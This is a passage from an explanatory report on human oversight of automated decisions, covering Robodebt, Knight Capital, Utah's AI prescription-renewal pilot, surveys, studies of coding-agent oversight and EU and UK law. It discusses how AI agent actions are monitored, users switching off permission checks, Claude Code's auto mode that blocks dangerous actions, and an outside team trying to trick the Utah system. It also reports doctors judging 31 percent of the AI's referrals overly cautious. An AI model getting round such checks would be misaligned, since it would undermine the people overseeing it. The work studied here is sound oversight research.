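The final count implies about 44,000 wrong findings. This is consistent with the Ford School's estimate of about 40,000 wrongly accused people, because some people had more than one finding against them. The better figure for the fully automated decisions is 85 percent.

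The 44 percent error rate for decisions that people took part in is almost as worrying. In 72 percent of the reversals announced by May 2017, the agency had originally averaged the claimant's quarterly wages. An employee who saw only the average could not tell that the claimant had earned the money in other weeks.

The state could return what it had taken from people's wages and tax refunds, but slowly. The Ford School says the plaintiffs waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, which was more than they had supposedly owed. A payment in the 2020s came too late to help someone who had missed rent in 2014 because the state was taking part of their wages.

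### Australia's averaged incomes

The Australian government made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. Through its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, it looked for people who had been overpaid welfare since the 2010–11 financial year. The software spread each person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, this method was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

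A simplified example shows how averaging creates a false debt. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Recipients can earn up to A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of it for every dollar above that. She has followed the rules and owes nothing.

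The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and applies that figure to the fortnights she was on benefits as well. That would cut her payment by A$425, to A$75. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates a debt of A$5,525.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in The Conversation that many recipients don't have a steady income, particularly students, whose academic year starts and ends at different times from the tax year.

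The government sent recipients a letter about a discrepancy and asked them to confirm or correct their income. Before the scheme, officials who noticed a mismatch typically got the fortnightly figures from the employer. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, some of them five years old, and if they could not, the government used the average. The burden of proof therefore moved to recipients, who had the fewest records. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from answering at all, and that the government passed some debts to private collectors.

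LSJ reports that in November 2014, before the scheme had made any decisions, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The government went ahead with the scheme the next year.

Recipients' appeals then gave the Department of Human Services a second chance to correct the error. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled against debts based on averaging, and other members reached similar decisions. The department did not appeal. According to The Canberra Times, an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The commission found that the department instead "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept using averaging for everyone else.

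Recipients who persisted could win their appeals, but the appeals system failed because the department did not apply the rulings to others with the same problem. Outside watchdogs did not stop the scheme either, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes the commission's damning comments on the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. Several of the commission's 57 recommendations aim to prevent officials from ignoring tribunal decisions again.

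The government had counted on the recovered money in its budget, so admitting the error would have been expensive. It gave up averaging only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, in the Federal Court. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Other totals count different things. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people, a count that leaves out those who never paid. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

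Most of the money was recoverable. A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. It included A$112 million in compensation, less than A$300 a person on average, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Refunds could not undo all the harm. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

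### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, had less than an hour to act on what it knew, while Michigan and Australia had years. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. An October 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, describes what happened.

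Knight's software split large customer orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges until it had bought or sold enough. In the days before the accident, a technician installed an update on seven of the eight servers that did this but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the update reused the switch that had once turned it on. The old function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. It made over four million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders.

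Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the order software and the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. A separate screen displayed the company's growing positions, but it had no automatic alarm, so someone had to notice the problem by watching it.

Once staff realised something was wrong, they had to find the cause while the market was open. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse.

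Review after trading was too slow to prevent large losses. The software was making about 1,500 trades a second and losing an average of $10 million a minute. If a supervisor had noticed the problem in two minutes and needed three more to stop it, the loss would still have been around $50 million.

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required US brokers to have automatic controls that check orders before they reach an exchange. The controls must block orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and reject orders that appear to be duplicates or to have an erroneous price or size. The broker must manage the controls directly and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

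Under this rule, people set the limits in advance and software enforces them, as with the kettle shop's cap on daily refunds, so nobody has to approve each trade. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The faulty trades left Knight with positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, those positions would have passed $2 million in the first second.

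Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. Little of the damage could be reversed, even though every trade was on record. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, because the people on the other side of the remaining trades had acted in good faith. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

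### What carries over from older software

None of these three systems used modern AI. MiDAS compared records according to fixed rules, Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and Knight's server ran obsolete code.

This should have made their faults easier to find than a language model's, because a language model may not repeat a mistake when an investigator reruns the case. A language model can also give a plausible reason for a bad decision, whereas Robodebt's arithmetic would not have seemed plausible to anyone who looked at the payslips.

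Better detection would have helped little in Michigan or Australia. The Australian government had legal advice and tribunal rulings, and ignored both. Replacing the averaging rule with a very capable model would not have given officials a reason to act on complaints while the debts still counted as savings. Knight, by contrast, was losing its own money and had every reason to stop at once, but it lacked a limit that could stop trading before anyone had diagnosed the fault. A company running a fast AI agent needs such a limit for the same reason.

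### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot uses a modern AI system, and the state planned the review before the system made any decisions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

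The company, Doctronic, began offering renewals in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. Despite the title, all parties signed it in October 2025. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose.

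Under the original agreement, the pilot has three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, the system sends the renewal and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The state has since made the first step stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance. This is a clear improvement, because 250 safe renewals of allergy tablets would be little evidence about blood thinners. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires doctors to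 check them all.

### Which medicines the system may renew

The list of permitted medicines has about 190 entries, including common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and birth control. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The monitoring exclusion is loose, since the list includes levothyroxine, whose users normally have periodic thyroid tests, and metformin, for which kidney tests are relevant according to the memo.

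In that May memo, the office proposed tighter limits after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. It wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The system would have to ask about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and pass any worrying answer to a doctor. Patients on these drugs, on long-term prednisone or the diuretic chlorthalidone would also need regular visits to a doctor. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital.

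These limits matter because a bad renewal is hard to undo. A patient can start taking the pills the same day, but in the third phase a doctor might not review the case until weeks later, if at all. The doctor could then cancel the remaining pills but could not reverse a haemorrhage.

### What the reviewing doctors found

The state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the remaining 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all recommended renewals.

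The 91 percent is the more useful number. The second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some. The State of Utah's presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, makes a fairer comparison, reporting that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another.

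The system passed the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 percent of those referrals overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would make the earlier results less relevant, because doctors checked a more cautious version.

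The reviewing doctors work with Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the doctor would probably both miss it, and their decisions would count as an agreement.

After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

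The pilot is also much smaller than the publicity suggests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data that journalists obtained from the state. The data show 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, so at most two groups of medicines could have passed 250 completed requests.

At that volume, random sampling would find very little. Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is about 65 a month, so a sample of 5 to 10 percent would contain three to seven. If 1 percent of renewals were dangerous, a 10 percent sample would include one about every 15 months, which is longer than the pilot's one-year term. Doctors could easily read all 65 renewals each month, and they should do so until the service grows.

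Nearly all the evidence so far therefore comes from prior approval. The pilot was still in its first phase in its seventh month, when Fierce Healthcare wrote about it. The published results cannot show how well doctors would catch mistakes after patients had received the pills.

### Objections to the pilot

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the service had started. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that people who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that a renewal often calls for individual judgement about whether a patient's condition has changed. The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board urging strong safeguards.

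The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board had objected mainly to the later phases.

Critics also wanted the AI to see patients' full medical records. Pharmacy records list the drugs a patient collected but leave out test results, diagnoses and a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. The office conceded in its May memo that this information matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring them to. It argued that clinics often approve renewals with little individual review, that pharmacists in most states can already extend some prescriptions using pharmacy records alone, and that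 about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

This comparison is partly fair, since people who run out of blood-pressure tablets are also at risk. But a pharmacist giving an emergency refill can see the patient and may know them. A better argument for the office's choice is that it keeps the service open to people without a doctor. How much harm that choice could do depends on how strictly the state limits the medicines.

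Another dispute was over responsibility for harm. The office found that Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now prohibits companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to insure against it or cover it themselves. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, had raised the same problem, according to TechTarget. She also warned that a company may substantially change an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny.

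Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the state approved three more health pilots in October, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review. Doctronic's first term ended that month, and the office had to decide whether to extend it. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, at $4 a renewal.

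### Which systems get written up

The Robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). No government would hold an inquiry that large into a system that worked. If a benefits agency's weekly audit catches a bad update on the second day, staff fix it and may leave no public record. Case reports therefore cannot show how often later review fails, or even whether it fails more often than it succeeds.

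Hindsight also makes warnings such as Knight's 97 emails look clearer than they were. No inquiry counted the mornings on which staff ignored similar messages and nothing happened. These cases cannot show that people would have decided better alone, and Michigan's staff helped to produce thousands of false accusations.

Utah avoids part of this problem because it committed to collecting results before anyone knew them. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, Doctronic must give the state a written report that includes any harm, complaints and lawsuits, so the results will be on record even if they are unremarkable. However, the patients chose to use an AI service, and may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than most. For a fair comparison, Utah would need independent doctors to review a random sample of ordinary clinic renewals in the same way.

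## Surveys, interviews and usage records

Inquiries and lawsuits show how particular systems failed, but not how many organisations let software decide alone. Several companies have polled managers to find out. Their figures for 2026 range from 5 to 75 percent, mainly because they counted different things.

### How many organisations automate decisions

Examples include four surveys from 2026. Info Support, a Dutch IT company, polled IT decision-makers, and behavioralengineer's *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* reports the result. Roy's *Not quite automatic* (2026) draws on a survey by 451 Research, part of S&P Global. ITSM.tools' *The State of AI in IT for 2026* (2026) covers AI in IT work. IBM polled chief executives, and Security Management summarises their answers in *Onderzoek IBM Europa loopt voorop in datagedreven AI*.

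| Survey | Who answered | What they said about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info Support | 400 IT decision-makers | It lets AI run processes fully or partly on its own | 5% |
| ITSM.tools | IT survey respondents | It fully trusts AI to make and execute operational decisions | 16% |
| ITSM.tools | IT survey respondents | It lets AI make some decisions alone in specific scenarios | 22% |
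| 451 Research | Businesses | It has a fully automated deployment of AI for decision optimisation | 22% |
| IBM | 2,000 chief executives | It uses AI agents at scale | 75% |

The kettle shop could appear in several of these rows. Its software refuses late claims by itself, and people do everything else. Its IT manager could truthfully say that AI runs a process partly on its own and that the shop has one fully automated deployment. The manager could not truthfully say that the shop fully trusts AI. If the shop also has dozens of agents that draft emails for staff to approve, its chief executive could say that it uses agents at scale.

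IBM's 75 percent is therefore weak evidence about decision automation, as is the average of 28 agents per business that Jitterbit (2026), a software vendor, found among companies that had deployed any. Small subgroups add uncertainty. IBM's figure for the Netherlands is 90 percent, but only 40 Dutch chief executives took part, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 77 to 96 percent.

The 451 Research figure is more relevant because it describes systems that act with minimal or no routine human involvement. But Roy also reports that 36 percent of enterprises automate financial transactions from end to end. If only 22 percent have any fully automated deployment, the two figures can't come from the same organisations answering about the same thing. The 36 percent may cover only firms that use AI in finance, or some respondents may not have counted payments as "decision optimisation".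 The article gives neither the number of respondents nor the exact questions.

Info Support's 5 percent looks low for a question that includes partial autonomy. It also doesn't show growth since the company's previous survey, *AI voorbij de hype* (2024), which measured integration rather than autonomy. In that survey, 3 percent of 414 Dutch organisations had fully integrated AI into their business processes, which is possible even if people still make every decision. Computable described the same 3 percent as having implemented AI on a large scale, which isn't the same as fully integrating it.

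Both sponsors could benefit commercially from their figures. Info Support's *AI in practice* offers help with putting AI into existing business systems, and a low figure suggests that many potential customers need that help. IBM sells AI agents, and a high figure may make other companies feel they are falling behind. These motives are a reason to look closely at the survey questions, though they don't show that the numbers are wrong.

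The surveys also differ on trust. Roy reports that the share of enterprises that fully trust their own AI's predictions fell from 25 percent in 2023 to 17 percent in 2026, while 62 percent of respondents to the ITSM.tools survey said their trust had increased. These findings are compatible because people can trust AI more than they used to without trusting it fully.

None of these surveys measures the share of decisions that software makes. A bank that automates only its card payments counts as one organisation but may automate millions of decisions a day. Surveys about AI can also miss older software. MiDAS and Robodebt decided hundreds of thousands of cases with simple rules that few managers would call AI.

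Gartner did use decisions as its unit when it predicted in 2025 that AI agents would augment or automate half of all business decisions by 2027. But this forecast combines augmentation with automation, so it could come true even if a person still made every one of those decisions. It therefore isn't comparable to the 5 or 22 percent.

### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

Managers may also misdescribe their own systems. For *Recruitment rewired*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence on hiring software from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (Carter, 2026). Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice the tools were often making the decisions.

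Hiring tools score how well each applicant fits the job. Employers generally required hiring managers to review the scores and choose who went through to the next stage. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers facing many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of applicants near the bottom of the ranking.

In the ICO's case study, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated, although a person clicked the button, while successful applicants in the same process get a real human decision.

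Suppose, as an extreme case of selective checking, that 500 people apply and the tool marks 50 green and 300 red. The manager carefully reads only the 50 greens and rejects 30 of them. The records would show that a person decided all 500 cases and disagreed with the software 30 times, which looks like active review. But if the tool had wrongly marked 40 good applicants red, the manager would miss all of them.

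The ICO doesn't say how many of the employers worked this way. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that these employers had volunteered to talk to the regulator. They were therefore probably more confident about their practices than most. Other employers are more open about leaving rejections to software. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely.

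An employer that believes its managers make the decisions would presumably say so in a survey. Surveys may therefore understate how much is automated.

### What the builders of 86 systems reported

The engineers who build an agent should know better than a chief executive where people intervene. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and focused on 86 systems in production or a pilot. The systems spanned 26 domains, including banking, healthcare and retail. They also interviewed 20 teams.

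Of the 60 systems for which someone answered the question, 68 percent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent ran fewer than five. This suggests that builders limited how long their agents ran without human intervention in 2025, but it doesn't show that people approved the agents' decisions before they took effect. The kettle shop's agent needs only about six steps to settle a complaint. If someone looked at the case after the last step, the agent would count among the 68 percent even though it had already sent the money.

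Pan and colleagues also report that 74 percent of the systems depended primarily on human evaluation. Only 31 respondents answered that question, and they could choose several methods. About 23 of them therefore used human checks, but these may not have been their main method. Another AI model judged the output in 52 percent of the systems, and 39 percent used both human checks and an AI judge.

The interviews are more informative about how the checks work. In one company, an agent suggests how to fix a technical fault and engineers carry out the fix, which is augmentation. Teams that use a judge model have it score its confidence in each answer. They sensibly combine review of exceptions with an audit sample, sending the doubtful answers to experts and picking some of the confident ones at random for checking.

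Feedback can still come late. One of these teams runs an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval. The team gets no quick signal when an answer is wrong and finds out from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

The sample leans towards successful teams, and towards people the researchers knew or met through events about building agents. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are also more than a year old, dating from April to November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, and at least in coding, people now let agents do more between checks.

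### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly about how they oversaw them. They found four kinds of oversight. Before starting, developers set limits, for instance by listing files the agent must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent and split it into small tasks. Some watched the agent as it worked, but this was rare. The developers talked mostly about reviewing the code after the agent had finished.

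Watching the agent may have seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and quick. One developer also found that an agent redirected halfway through a task rarely got back on track, so it was easier to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing finished code had its own difficulties. Developers understood the agent's code less well than code they had written, and there was a lot of it. Each time the agent corrected something, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed other parts. They took four shortcuts:

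- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the list of changes or the agent's explanation for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The developer reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents helps only if they make different mistakes, and two agents that misread the same vague instruction may well agree on the wrong answer.

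Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that nobody could check in full. That is fair for a prototype, where one developer was happy to let the agent "run wild". The shortcuts are riskier for code that other people depend on, because plans that looked sound and tests that passed misled participants in the experiments described earlier. Some developers interviewed were stricter. One who worked on a larger system read and approved every line, partly because colleagues relied on someone knowing how the code worked.

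Interviews like these are good for learning why people take shortcuts, but they can't show how often people take each one. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

### What coding-agent records show

Usage records avoid that problem because they show what people did. Anthropic keeps such records for Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could turn approval off.

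Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5 percent for new users.

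Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but the rate doesn't prove that experienced users are more vigilant. Users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action, which users who approve each step can do by refusing it. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. About 32 percent supplied corrections or missing technical context, while 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

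The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. These stops work as exceptions, and on complex tasks they were more frequent than interruptions by people.

People hand over some kinds of decision much more readily than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, with 12 for people who knew the subject well and five for novices. The analysis left out sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of the total and probably the most automated.

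Anthropic also studied a separate, broader sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73 percent of the actions had a human in the loop in some way and that only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions based on individual actions alone, so it could easily have missed a person who reviewed the work later. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so the figures are weak evidence about welfare claims or refunds.

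A user's approval may be weak evidence of careful review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, so they were willing to say no when they had something substantial to judge.

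In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace step-by-step approval with "auto mode" as the default for individual and team plans. Users were already starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. In auto mode, software screens each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The user has to approve actions again only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In a controlled test by Anthropic, the software stopped 89 percent of dangerous commands, compared with less than 14 percent for paid testers who were asked to approve each step. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

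Anthropic also tried to measure harm in real use. Among sessions its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, flagged sessions are not typical of all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage there will be lower even if the agent does just as much damage. A random sample of all sessions in each mode would be a fairer test, provided the reviewers didn't know the mode.

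## What the law requires of human review

A manager who clicks "reject" without reading the application has only formally made the decision. Lawmakers who want people to control automated decisions therefore have to specify what a person must do and when. They have set three separate requirements: a person must take part before the decision takes effect, the affected person must be able to contest it afterwards, and people must keep overseeing the system as a whole.

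Suppose a woman applies online for a €10,000 loan. The bank's software refuses her within seconds because a credit agency has given her a low score. The score is wrong because the agency added a stranger's unpaid debt to her record.

A bank's automated system might refuse a woman a loan because a credit agency has attributed someone else's debt to her. If the law requires a bank employee to make the decision, the employee may catch the error, but only by checking the data behind her credit score. If the law gives her a right to contest the refusal, she can show that the debt isn't hers, though she may wait weeks for the money. If the law only requires the bank to oversee the system, the bank may eventually notice that the agency confuses people with similar names, but it could fix that problem without ever reopening her case.

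### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

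If a bank relies on its contract with a customer or on her consent to automate a decision, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement before the decision is therefore the default, but review afterwards is often allowed instead.

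The word "solely" is the weak point, because a bank could have an employee confirm every refusal, and a credit agency could argue that it only supplies a number. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the credit agency's argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that the lender had made the decision.

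The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Under SCHUFA's reading, nobody could have given the applicant a proper explanation, because the lender didn't know how the agency had produced the score and the agency had supposedly made no decision.

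The Court gave no figure for "strongly". A score probably determines the result if a bank's staff confirm 990 of the 1,000 refusals it suggests, but probably doesn't if they lend to 400 of those applicants after reading their payslips. Agreement alone proves little because the scores may be good, and a court would also have to look at what the staff did.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. This makes the right to contest a decision far more useful, because someone judged on a stranger's debt can't dispute it without being told that it counted against them.

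A newer law, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, fits her case better. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 and let borrowers request human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, so she does not have to prove that the software decided alone. She can ask the bank to explain the assessment and review its decision.

### The amendment that has not passed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that included a rewrite of Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the rewrite would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The rewrite would also have let banks rely on the contract exception even where an employee could have made the decision. It would have kept the right to contest a decision.

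The Council, which represents the member states, deleted the rewrite from its first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Parliament should settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the two sides can negotiate only after that. The original Article 22 applies until they reach a deal.

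### Complaints to online platforms

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires human involvement in review after the fact. When a user complains about a decision such as an automatic removal, the platform must decide the complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means.

It is arguable whether "supervision" requires a person to read each complaint. An employee who spot-checks a few of the thousands of complaints decided by software is supervising in some sense, but the user who complained may still have dealt only with software. Reading every complaint would be expensive but feasible for the largest platforms. At one minute each, the 15.4 million complaints that TikTok handled in half a year would take about 257,000 hours, or the work of roughly 285 full-time staff. A minute may be enough to recognise an artistic nude but is too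 short for most disputes about hate speech.

### Continuing oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Systems that score people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, like a bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

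Neither article requires a person to approve each loan decision. A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 also doesn't give the woman who was refused a loan a way to appeal. It helps her only indirectly, since good oversight might have exposed the agency's mix-ups before she applied.

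These duties were due to start for credit scoring on 2 August 2026, but a separate part of the omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2028. Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so a bank could use an old scoring model for years without coming under Article 14.

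The Act also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Article 14 would probably not have covered a system like Robodebt, which averaged incomes by simple arithmetic. Article 22 does cover such software, because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company making a significant automated decision usually no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can rely on ordinary legal grounds, such as its legitimate interests, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain tightly restricted. All the Act's data-protection provisions are now in force, according to the ICO's *Human review*.

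A British bank may refuse a loan automatically if it offers a proper review afterwards. For most decisions, Parliament has moved the main safeguard from before the decision to after it. This saves companies a good deal of work, but it makes the protection depend on people knowing they can complain.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it. The ICO's recruitment guidance applies this strictly, and counts a decision as solely automated when a manager rejects low-ranked applicants at a glance. Its audit guidance tells organisations to give reviewers suitable qualifications, training, independence and a manageable caseload, and to log each override with the reasons. It also suggests testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information, much like the planted errors discussed earlier. The ICO also wants organisations to be able to reverse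 the work of a "rogue human reviewer", which is sensible given the experiment in which people made a model's predictions slightly worse.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal right to human review of automated decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons or explain how to get them, but the Act does not require a person to reconsider the refusal.

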